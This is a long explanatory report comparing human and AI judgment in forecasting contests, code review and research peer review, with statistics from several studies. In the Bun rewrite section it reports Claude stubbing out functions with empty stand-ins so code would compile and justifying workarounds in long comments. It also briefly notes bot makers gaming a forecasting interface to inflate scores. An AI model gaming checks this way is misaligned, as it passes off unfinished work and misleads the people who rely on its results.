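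A user's preference for an answer doesn't establish that the answer is factually correct. A user may truly prefer a reply that gives the wrong drug dose, and a single label can't separate that preference from the user's mistake about the dose.

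## Human and AI forecasters

With preferences, it can be unclear whose answer should count as ground truth. Forecasting largely avoids this problem because events supply the answer. An AI also can't have seen the answer in its training data, because nobody knows it yet.

An example of a forecasting question is whether OpenAI will file to sell shares to the public before March 15, 2026. The question's writer specifies exactly what will count as a yes. Forecasters then give probabilities, and after the deadline the organizers resolve the question, meaning they record the outcome and score everyone. The OpenAI question is binary, meaning its answer is yes or no. Other questions are multiple-choice or numeric. For a numeric question, such as what gasoline will cost in April, forecasters spread their probability over a range of values.

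### How to score a probability

A single outcome can't show whether 70% was a good forecast, since events with a 70% chance fail to happen 30% of the time. Researchers therefore average scores over many questions. One common measure, the Brier score, is the same squared error that Alur, Raghavan and Shah used for probabilities of disease. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

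The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters do best on average by reporting what they really believe. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect these scores:

| Reported probability | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

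For this person, exaggerating to 90% is as bad as answering 50%.

### Professional forecasters against bots

The forecasting platform Metaculus has compared people with AI six times since 2024. It compares a team of ten Pros, whom it selects for their records on the platform, with a team of the ten best bots, which are automated forecasters built on language models. Metaculus picks the bots by their scores on questions that the Pros don't answer, so a bot can't join the team by getting lucky on the questions used for the comparison. On a binary question, a team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. In the spring 2026 round, the Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other. The bots forecast during the last 90 minutes, without seeing the Pros' numbers.

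If the event happens, the bot team's score on a binary question is

**100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability)**

If the event doesn't happen, the formula uses the probability each team gave to it not happening. A negative score means the Pros did better. If the Pros gave 60% to the actual outcome, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 49%, and −0.26 means they gave it 59.8%.

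| Round | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| May–August 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The last interval is calculated from the p-value of 0.935 reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A p-value that high means that two equally good teams would usually differ by more than these two did through luck alone, but either team could still be several points better. The change between mid-2025 and early 2026 is much clearer, because those two intervals don't overlap.

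Some human strengths don't show up in the averages. In the spring round, the Pros did better on 64% of the 99 questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Nine of the ten Pros also outscored every individual bot that spring, though by summer only four did. The gap between bots and Pros was smaller when each group's forecasts were combined than when forecasters were compared individually. One likely reason is that the Pros could read each other's forecasts, so combining them added less.

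The Pros' scores may not measure unaided human judgment. De Neufville (2026), who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis.

People and AI systems also compete individually in the Metaculus Cup. In the spring 2026 Cup, people took the top two places and Preseen's AI came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places, the first time an AI had won, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). The Cup has only about 50 questions, so luck plays a large part in who wins.

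### Superforecasters and the market price

The nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Software generates half of the questions from data such as economic statistics and share prices. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and often concern one-off events, where judgment should matter more.

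AI matched the superforecasters on the data questions in May 2026. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that a system from Cassi AI had become the first AI to rank above them on the market questions. Overall, the difference between Cassi's system and the superforecasters could easily be chance (p = 0.41).

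The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in July 2024, so they and the newer AI systems answered different questions, and the institute has to adjust statistically for differences in difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing new AI systems with human results this old. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute itself acknowledges that its adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in fall 2026.

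Everyone who answers a market question can see a recent market price, which is a crowd's estimate of the probability. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated what a forecaster would score by repeating that price. On ForecastBench's index, always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. Repeating the price would score 70.9, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi's system. An AI system could therefore get most of its lead over a forecaster who always answers 50% by copying the crowd, so its rank doesn't show that it could do without human judgment.

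Index values from different months aren't comparable. The superforecasters' forecasts hadn't changed, but their score fell by 4.7 points in four months because the questions in the pool had become harder.

### Where people might still have an advantage

Anyone can see a question's format before forecasting starts, so format would be an easy way to route questions. Metaculus reports the bot team's score by format for two of the rounds:

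| | April–June 2025 | January–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | −14.8 | −2.5 |
| Multiple-choice | −32.9 | −5.0 |
| Numeric | −23.2 | +3.5 |

In 2025 the Pros led the bots by 23 points on numeric questions, but by the next comparison the bots were slightly ahead. Someone still sending numeric questions to people because of the 2025 results would probably have gained nothing, which is a reason to repeat such measurements as models change. The interface may explain some of the bots' progress. Bots submit detailed probability curves through software, while people have to click on a screen. Some bot makers exploited this to inflate their scores, and Metaculus had to change the format of the affected questions.

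Multiple-choice was the bots' worst format in both of these rounds and in early 2025. That consistency makes it a reasonable candidate for questions to assign to humans, but the 2026 figure comes from only nine questions. Sending those nine to the Pros would have raised the bot team's average by less than half a point.

In 2024, people may have had an advantage over AI on topics with little news coverage. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment from that year by Halawi and colleagues in which AI came close to ordinary human forecasters, especially when people were still uncertain and at least five relevant news articles were available. AI has since become much better at finding information. De Neufville gives the example of Preseen's system reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and estimates that AI can do a week of human research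 in half an hour. AI still can't read some web pages that people can, which gives people an advantage when a forecast depends on one of those pages, at least until developers fix the problem.

Human forecasters may keep an advantage for longer on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, such as a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Experts Alexander spoke to in 2026 thought that AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these questions, but they wouldn't guess how it compared with an average smart person. They were working on a benchmark to measure this. People may also find conditional questions harder, so the earlier test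 doesn't establish a human advantage, and until the benchmark has results, the evidence for one is the experts' opinion.

Causal questions are harder to score. If the economy does badly after a Democratic win, it may be because the economy was already weak, which helped the Democrats win. Researchers can't rerun the election with a different result to see what it caused. The institute is therefore studying forecasts of *Freeciv*, a strategy game that they can replay from a saved point after changing one thing.

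Routing questions about AI progress to people wouldn't have helped. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated that progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year, and it did.

There is less evidence about long-range forecasts. Good Judgment points out that Metaculus's comparisons use questions that resolve within months. Nobody can yet score today's AI on events years away. Good Judgment also describes superforecasters who barely changed their forecast of a central bank decision after dramatic news, and were right. It argues that an AI relying on market prices would have moved with the market. Humans may plausibly be better at not overreacting to news, but one decision isn't enough evidence to establish this.

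### Averaging human and AI forecasts

When two yes/no verdicts disagree, someone has to choose between them. Two probabilities can simply be averaged, so nobody needs to know which forecaster to trust on which question. For any binary question,

**Brier score of the average forecast = average of the two Brier scores − (gap between the forecasts)² ÷ 4**

Suppose people forecast a 50% chance of an event, an AI forecasts 70%, and the event happens. Their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.09, which average 0.17. The average of the two forecasts, 60%, scores 0.16. The difference of 0.01 is the squared gap between the forecasts divided by four (0.2² ÷ 4).

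In this case the AI alone would have done even better. Over many questions, averaging two forecasters' predictions beats the better forecaster if their Brier scores differ by less than half of the average squared gap between their forecasts. Two equally good forecasters who sometimes disagree will therefore always gain by averaging, but the gain may be small. If their forecasts always differ by 10 percentage points, averaging improves the Brier score by only 0.0025.

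The experiments fit this rule. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* describes AIA Forecaster, a system that was less accurate than prediction-market prices. However, averaging its forecasts with the prices was more accurate than using the prices alone. In contrast, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports on a contest to predict which new ventures would do well. The best AI model did much better than the people, and combining it with the best human expert gave worse predictions than using the model alone.

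Combining bots with each other involves the same trade-off. In Metaculus's summer round, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, far worse than the ten best. But how much the bots' forecasts differ also matters. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that many leading models make very similar forecasts, so adding another one helps little. Grok 4 contributed more than its share because its forecasts were less like the others'. People might be useful for the same reason, even when they are slightly less accurate than AI.

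Showing an AI the human forecast is less reliable than averaging the two. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which models became 17% to 28% more accurate after seeing the median human forecast. On ForecastBench, seeing the market price raised the score of the institute's own baseline models from 51.5 to 68.1. But they would have scored 70.9 by repeating the price, so their changes to it made the forecasts worse on average. People made the same kind of mistake in the economists' fact-checking experiment, where they often did worse than the AI prediction they were shown.

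The market price can also suggest where AI forecasts are most worth adding. Dominus found that forecasters, nearly all of them AI systems, did best relative to the market when the price was near 50%. About half of the market questions had prices within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%, leaving little room to improve on the market.

### How a search can find niches that don't exist

Anyone can divide a set of results by topic, format, country and horizon until people seem to lead somewhere. Suppose people and AI are equally good at everything, and a researcher sorts 200 questions into 20 categories of ten. The researcher tests each category for a human lead at the 5% level, so each test has a 5% chance of finding one by luck. If the tests are independent, all 20 come out clean with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The chance of at least one false human niche is therefore

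**1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%**

A category that passed the test by luck would also appear to have a large human lead. The confidence interval from Metaculus's spring round implies that scores on individual questions had a standard deviation of about 18 points, so a category of ten questions would need a human lead of about 10 points to pass. The bots' 5-point deficit on nine multiple-choice questions could easily be luck, and so could their 3.5-point lead on 27 numeric ones.

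Researchers can guard against lucky results by naming the promising category in advance and testing it on new questions. A category that passed by luck has a 5% chance of passing again. Across all 20 categories, the chance that any passes both tests by luck is about 5%, down from 64% with one test.

If people really lead by 5 points in the chosen category, the second test must include about 80 new questions from that category to have an 80% chance of confirming the lead. Testing all 20 categories at once, with a correction for the number of tests, would take about 175 questions in each, or 3,500 in total.

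Metaculus surveyed bot makers about what made their bots successful. Four of the 33 features it tested had p-values below 0.05, but none remained significant after it corrected for the number of tests.

Dominus faced a larger version of this problem with ForecastBench, testing 527 sets of forecasts against the market price. After correction, 442 were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. Dominus still gives weight to the two strongest results, for Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017), because other people had singled them out three weeks earlier. But the institute had singled out Cassi's system because of its high score on the same leaderboard, so the test partly reused the results that had drawn attention to it. The superforecasters' result is better evidence, because the institute had chosen them as its human benchmark before the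 outcomes were known. On 57 market questions, their Brier score was 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the market.

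## Human and AI code reviewers

In a code review, someone reads a proposed change to a program and decides whether to merge it into the program. On GitHub, a site where developers share and work on code, a proposed change is called a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. A forecast can eventually be checked against events, but no single outcome shows whether every judgment in a code review was right.

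Code reviewers have to decide whether a change is correct, whether it is safe, whether it fits the program's design, and whether it belongs in the project at all. They can often answer the first two questions by running something, such as a test. The other two depend on what the maintainers intend. Many developers therefore expect AI to take over the search for bugs and leave people to handle design, requirements and project context.

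### Catching planted bugs

An early test of AI reviewers covered only bugs. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, described CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to point out problems in code written by ChatGPT. To get bugs with known answers, the researchers planted them:

1. A contractor edited a ChatGPT answer to add a subtle bug, and wrote down what it was.
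2. The contractor checked that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. Other contractors, ChatGPT and CriticGPT each reviewed the code.
4. Raters who knew about the planted bug, but not who had written each review, scored the reviews.

The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Both AI models still caught far more of the planted bugs than the contractors did, even though the second step favored bugs that AI tends to miss. Raters preferred the AI reviews to the human ones more than 80% of the time, and 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself. The ChatGPT set included only bugs that a contractor had already caught, so it left out the bugs people miss.

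The AI models also invented more bugs than people did. Longer reviews caught more real bugs but contained more false ones, and the researchers could adjust this balance. They had CriticGPT generate 28 candidate reviews and chose the one with the highest value of

**predicted quality + bonus × number of passages criticized**

A larger bonus favors longer reviews. In another arrangement, contractors edited CriticGPT's reviews, often deleting its comments and less often adding their own. The edited reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and had fewer invented bugs. CriticGPT alone did not achieve as good a combination at any bonus setting. People added value mainly by removing false alarms, as the arbitrators did in the London mammography study.

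CriticGPT could also help identify which answers people should recheck. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT answers that one contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a contractor who saw its criticism found a serious fault 24% of the time. A second contractor who rechecked "flawless" answers without CriticGPT found one 6% of the time. The difference may be partly because CriticGPT picked out worse answers and partly because its criticism pointed contractors to the faults.

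Most of the code in this study was short and self-contained. No maintainers had plans for it, so questions about design or whether anyone wanted the change rarely came up.

### Changes that pass the tests but not the maintainers

Those questions do arise in METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. An automated grader runs tests on each AI solution. METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. The changes came from five AI models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025).

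Depending on the model, the maintainers would have merged only about a third to a half of the AI changes that passed the tests. METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had actually merged, and they accepted only 68% of those. To account for this strictness, METR divided the AI acceptance rates by 68%, so a rate of 34% became 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes.

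The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes: some were badly written or ignored the project's standards, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the problem. The last two are correctness failures that the tests missed, so the maintainers' advantage over the tests wasn't limited to judging quality or fit. The mix of reasons also varied between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, while GPT-5 was much weaker in code quality than the Claude models.

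Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works. METR found little sign of this in its sample. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and the tests had rejected a valid solution to only one problem.

METR doesn't conclude that AI couldn't write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. The study also compares maintainers with automated tests, not with AI reviewers. An AI reviewer with the same code and the project's standards might have rejected many of the same changes.

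### How often developers act on comments

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) directly compares human and AI reviewers, using 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025. The AI reviewers included GitHub Copilot, CodeRabbit and Claude Code. An AI model sorted the comments by type, and its labels agreed well with a human check.

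More than 95% of the AI comments suggested an improvement to the code or pointed out a defect. About half of the human comments suggested improvements, but people asked many more questions than the AI tools did. In 31% of their comments on human-written code, people were trying to understand the change, such as by asking why the author had removed something. People also pointed authors to examples elsewhere in the project, which the AI tools rarely did.

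Some comments contained replacement code that the author could accept directly. Authors adopted these suggestions much more often when they came from people:

| Type of suggestion | From people | Adopted | From AI | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 20,166 | 59.2% | 53,501 | 16.8% |
| Defect | 616 | 53.7% | 33,019 | 16.7% |
| Explaining a convention or practice | 2,038 | 75.8% | too few | – |
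| All types | 25,673 | 56.5% | 88,011 | 16.6% |

The gap is nearly as wide for defects as for improvements, so the types of problem that AI reviewers raised can't explain it. But the AI tools made more than three times as many suggestions, and authors adopted almost equal numbers from people (about 14,500) and AI (about 14,600). For defects, authors adopted about 5,500 AI suggestions and only about 330 human ones. People may often describe a defect in words instead of writing the fix, and the table wouldn't include those comments.

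Adoption is also an imperfect measure of quality. A human reviewer can often block a merge, so an author may accept a suggestion to get the change merged, but the author can ignore an AI comment without offending anyone. Between 85% and 87% of the conversations that an AI started ended with its first comment.

### Concerns that AI reviewers missed

Human reviewers should be most likely to outperform AI on code that no test can check. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied instruction files, which tell coding agents (AI systems that write and change code) how to behave in a project, such as which commands to run or which folders to leave alone. The researchers first compared the comments that people and AI had made on changes to these files. They then gave three AI tools the same changes, with access to the whole project, and counted how many of 1,912 human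 concerns each tool raised.

OpenCode, running DeepSeek-v4-pro, raised 3.9% of them. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, raised 3.2%, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, raised 1.3%. The table shows six of the 16 types of concern:

| Concern | Share of human comments | Share of AI comments | Human concerns found by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something is missing | 24.6% | 5.4% | 27 of 648 (4.2%) |
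| A fact is wrong | 7.8% | 2.5% | 10 of 199 (5.0%) |
| The text has no practical value | 5.6% | 0.4% | 1 of 146 (0.7%) |
| A command or link won't work | 5.1% | 8.2% | 9 of 134 (6.7%) |
| The rule shouldn't exist | 3.9% | 0.2% | 5 of 98 (5.1%) |
| Spelling or formatting | 2.8% | 19.0% | 2 of 76 (2.6%) |

The first two columns fit the idea that people handle intentions and AI handles surface details, but the last column gives much less support to Yang and colleagues' conclusion that AI is "structurally blind" to concerns that need human judgment. The tools missed nearly everything, including 74 of the 76 concerns about spelling and formatting, which need little judgment. The best tools did better on concerns about whether a rule should exist than on those about formatting.

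Another explanation is that the same text can raise many valid concerns, and reviewers rarely choose the same ones. Together, the three tools found 132 of the human concerns, but only three of those appeared in all three tools' reviews. A second human reviewer might also have repeated few of the first one's concerns. Yang and colleagues didn't measure this, so it is unclear how much of the gap is specific to people and AI and how much would appear between any two reviewers.

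The concerns that only human reviewers raised often mattered. Authors later acted on 71% of the concerns that all three tools missed, compared with 55% of those that at least one tool found. These rates are somewhat inflated because the researchers partly used the authors' actions to decide which concerns were valid.

Results on ordinary code are better but vary widely. In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) found that eight AI models detected 15% to 31% of the issues people had raised on 350 pull requests. Yang and colleagues cite two other benchmarks, in which single tools found 20% to 32% and the strongest found 73% to 77%. Given this range, the choice of benchmark probably matters as much as the choice of model.

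All of these studies treat human comments as the ground truth, so they can't count issues that people missed and AI caught. The CriticGPT study avoided this problem by using planted bugs.

### Knowledge that could be written down

Knowledge about a project, like a patient's history, gives people an advantage only until someone shares it with the AI. Some of this knowledge is already in the project. One human reviewer in the study by Yang and colleagues noticed that an instruction file mentioned a folder that didn't exist, which an AI tool could find out by listing the folders. Yet the tools missed all 38 concerns about such invented content, so access to the facts wasn't enough.

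Other knowledge exists only in someone's head or in an old discussion. One author had decided to focus on Python 3.12 and ignore graphics processors for now. Codex recommended supporting an older version and adding graphics processors. A sentence in the project's instructions could have prevented that. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, reading the requests and discussions linked to a change also helps Copilot's reviewer notice code that works but doesn't meet the project's requirements. GitHub doesn't report how many more problems this catches.

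All eight models in Kumar's study did worse when the prompt included extra information about the surrounding code. But even the longest prompts had only about 2,500 tokens (words or parts of words), so this is weak evidence about tools that can search a whole project.

A reviewer can also misjudge a change by using information newer than the change itself. Yang and colleagues report that Codex and Claude Code both "invented" the claim that Java 25 was the latest version with long-term support, when a person had confirmed that it was Java 21. But Java 25 does have long-term support and was released in September 2025. If the change predates that release, the tools were applying later facts to it, and knowing its date would have been enough to avoid the mistake.

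Some review questions have no answer until someone makes a decision. In another project, a reviewer asked whether the maintainers were certain they wanted AI to use a particular feature. A better AI could predict their decision, just as it could predict which of two replies a user would prefer, but it couldn't decide for them unless they let it. Of the work humans still do better, this is the part most likely to last, although it depends more on the maintainers' authority than on their accuracy. Their decisions aren't very consistent either, since METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had merged.

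### More code than people can read

AI is producing code faster than people can review it. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average change a person submitted at Meta grew by 105.9% in a year, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. Together, these figures imply about three times as much new code per developer. Coding agents accounted for more than 80% of the growth, and the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

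Open-source projects often skip human review of code written by AI agents. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by coding agents and found no recorded review for 61% of them and only AI reviews for another 23%. People took part in reviewing about 16%, and more than a quarter of their comments gave instructions to an agent instead of assessing the code.

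Acceptance rates are weak evidence about human judgment, because a project may accept a change that nobody read closely. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found that projects accepted 83% of Codex's pull requests on average, and 92% of those that changed documentation. Even people who read the code may rely on how plausible it looks or whether it passes the tests, as *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier research.

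A rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, shows what a person can still read when the volume of code is extreme. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes translating 535,496 lines from the language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors. One engineer, Jarred Sumner, supervised up to 64 copies of an early version of Claude Fable 5 at a time. They finished in 11 days and added more than a million lines, an average of over 60 lines a minute around the clock. Anthropic, which makes Claude, owns Bun and employs Sumner.

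Sumner put much of the human effort into instructions and checks instead of individual lines. Before the translation began, Sumner spent three hours discussing with Claude how Zig patterns should look in Rust. This produced a 600-line guide, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. Sumner read the guide and a table of rules for managing memory, and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

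Two other copies of Claude then reviewed each piece of code. They saw the change but not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and were told to assume the change was wrong. Sumner checked whether these reviewers were catching real differences from the old code, and compared much of the old and new code by hand. When something went wrong, Sumner changed the instructions instead of correcting the code.

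For example, Claude replaced some functions with empty stand-ins when asked to make the code compile, and it wrote long comments to justify workarounds. A person noticed that Claude was following the words of the request but not its purpose. Sumner then told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it. They could enforce that rule once they had it, and the problem stopped within hours.

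Before merging the new code, Sumner required it to pass all of Bun's existing tests, more than 57,000 on each operating system, and made sure that the tests were running. The rewrite still introduced 19 known regressions, things that used to work and stopped working. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, Rust left a line out of the finished program because the line was inside a check meant only for testing. The tests, the AI reviewers and Sumner had all missed these errors.

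A translation is also unusually easy to supervise. The old program defined what the new one should do, so nobody had to decide which features users wanted. A team building something new wouldn't have that reference, so the Bun rewrite isn't good evidence that one engineer could supervise as much work on a new program.

### Choosing changes by risk

Meta's RADAR system merges a code change without human review only if the change passes several checks. Fixed rules first exclude certain files and kinds of code, such as open-source code and code covered by financial reporting law. A machine-learning model then scores the risk that the change will cause a production incident, a failure in a live service. Finally, an AI reviewer reads the code. It must be at least 8 out of 10 confident, find that every part of the change belongs to a safe category, such as deleting unused code, and detect no warning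 signs, such as high complexity.

The limit on the risk score depends on where the change came from. These are typical settings, which each part of the company can adjust:

| Source of the change | Changes that qualify |
|---|---|
| Approved AI tasks with a good record | Lowest-risk 50% |
| Other AI tools | Lowest-risk 20% |
| People | Lowest-risk 5% |

The limit is strictest for people, perhaps because the approved AI tasks are narrow and repetitive. To qualify, a task must have caused no incidents in the previous 60 days, and developers must have rejected or later reversed few of its changes. Meta can therefore route a change partly by the record of the task that produced it.

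RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Developers later reversed RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and the incident rate was one-fiftieth as high. But RADAR selects changes that look safe, so they should cause fewer problems whoever reviews them. The rates also include some changes that RADAR reviewed but didn't merge itself. A fairer test would send a random half of the qualifying changes to human reviewers and compare the results.

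Experts examined the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them. Adams and colleagues don't say how many incidents there were or how the experts reached that conclusion.

Meta also raised one limit from the lowest-risk 25% of changes to the lowest-risk 50%. Adams and colleagues report that this did not reduce safety, but they do not give separate incident rates for before and after the increase. A company that wants to raise its own limit would need those figures. It would also need to check some of the changes that skip human review, because the main danger of such a system, according to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), is that it rates a risky change as safe.

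RADAR's risk score covers correctness and safety better than design or purpose. A feature can be safe even if nobody wants it. Meta partly deals with this by approving types of task in advance. For example, people have already decided they want unused code deleted before an AI proposes a specific deletion.

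## Judging research papers and proposals

Code reviewers decide both whether a change is correct and whether the project wants it. Reviewers of research similarly decide whether a piece of work contains errors and whether it is new and important enough to publish, fund or do. Several studies from 2026 suggest that AI is now better at finding errors, while people are still better at judging novelty and importance. If so, it would be easy to decide where to use human reviewers, because anyone can separate the two questions before reading a paper.

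Studies comparing AI and human reviews seem to contradict each other, largely because they differ in who judged the reviews and what the reviewers were trying to do. In some, AI reviews beat good human reviews on every criterion, while in others, authors prefer the human reviews on most criteria.

### AI reviews against well-paid human ones

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares AI reviews with 134 human reviews of 124 papers. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a service started at Harvard that gives university faculty feedback on drafts before they submit them to journals. King and Worthington used every eligible submission from 2019 to 2026 rather than picking the best reviews. They consider the whole set unusually good because experts choose the reviewers, who are paid for each review and can expect more work if they do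 well. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of the review they received as high or very high.

Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers in two ways, either with the human reviewers' instructions and no tools or with instructions written for an AI and access to web search. GPT-5.5, from a different company, then compared the human and AI reviews of each paper on a fixed list of topics relevant to that paper. Former editors of major journals also judged a sample of the pairs without knowing which review was the AI's.

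The AI reviews beat the human reviews by wide margins on every criterion. They made incorrect claims about a third as often and cited no invented sources.

In *Is AI review better than human review?*, the computational biologist Heng Li (2026) objects to both AI models and former editors as judges of paper reviews. Li cites Baumann and colleagues, who criticized the use of AI judges because AI models think alike. For example, GPT-5.5 might favor Claude's reviews because it would have raised the same points. Li also argues that former editors who hadn't read a paper as closely as its author or reviewers couldn't assess the scientific depth of a review.

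King and Worthington anticipated part of this. They rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to see whether the judge was rewarding AI prose. They also checked each review's claims against the manuscript to catch reviews that were fluent but wrong. They report that AI did better by every measure they could construct.

Rewriting the reviews removes only a preference for style. If two models tend to treat the same criticisms as important, one will still favor the other's reviews. The human editors are a better answer to that objection, and checking claims for accuracy doesn't depend much on taste. However, someone who hasn't studied the paper may not notice when an accurate criticism is trivial.

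The task also suited thorough reviewers, because RapidPeer asks for comprehensive, constructive comments and tells reviewers not to focus on whether a paper is good enough for a particular journal. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that AI can write more accurate and complete feedback than paid experts, but weak evidence about whether AI or experts would be better at choosing which papers to publish. King and Worthington also did not measure whether the AI reviews helped authors improve their papers more than the human reviews did.

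### One AI review for each of 22,977 papers

Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, describe a much larger trial at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. They added one AI review to the human reviews of all 22,977 papers that reached full review, for less than $1 per paper. The AI looked for different kinds of weakness in separate stages, then criticized and revised its draft. Its reviews contained no scores or recommendations, and everyone could see that they came from an AI.

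Authors and committee members could then rate reviews on nine criteria, using a scale from −2 to 2. The AI reviews did better on six. The table shows eight of the nine differences:

| | AI's average lead over human reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising new points | +0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to research design | +0.49 |
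| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
| Not overemphasizing minor issues | −0.38 |

Authors favored the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. In written comments, though, the most common complaint was that the AI judged a paper's novelty, significance and impact poorly. Nitpicking and excessive length were also among the five most common complaints.

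Of the committee members who responded, 49% thought the AI review had missed points that a human would probably have caught, while 14% disagreed. Almost as many (47%) thought it had found problems that a human would have had difficulty catching. We would expect these answers if humans and AI caught different problems, but they are impressions rather than counts of what the reviews missed or found.

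Respondents chose to answer, and they knew which reviews were AI-written. Authors submitted 2,500 ratings of human reviews but only 575 of AI reviews, so the two sets of ratings may come from different kinds of author. Only 14% of the committee members who responded said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

### Why other authors preferred human reviews

Lemberger and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite. According to Li, authors in their study rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness.

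One possible reason is that the AAAI-26 system was more elaborate than a single prompt. Another is that AAAI-26 did not require authors to answer the AI's comments, whereas journals usually expect a reply to every point. Li has seen an AI produce more than 30 points about one paper. Authors may find such a list useful if they can ignore most of it, but may resent it if they have to answer every point. Li knows of no study that has tested AI reviews under ordinary journal conditions.

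Authors are imperfect judges too, because they may favor whichever review requires less work from them. Li acknowledges this but considers a long review that misses the main scientific problem far worse.

King and Worthington mention two journal studies that also seem to conflict. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. At a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews were AI-written rated the AI reviews of 40 manuscripts above the human ones on five of seven criteria. Both results could be right, because the first study compared the points reviewers raised and the second relied on editors' ratings.

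For *CMU Paper Reviewer*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had expert scientists judge every point in a review separately. GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. An editor couldn't route papers to that top reviewer, though, because nobody knows who it will be until all the reviews are in.

### Finding planted errors

Planted errors, as in the CriticGPT experiment, give reviewers a target that doesn't depend on anyone's taste. In October 2026, Brian and colleagues inserted errors into clinical trial reports and compared who could find more. Li, who is otherwise critical of AI reviews, accepts that spotting errors is one of AI's strengths, but argues that the exercise has little in common with ordinary review in the life sciences.

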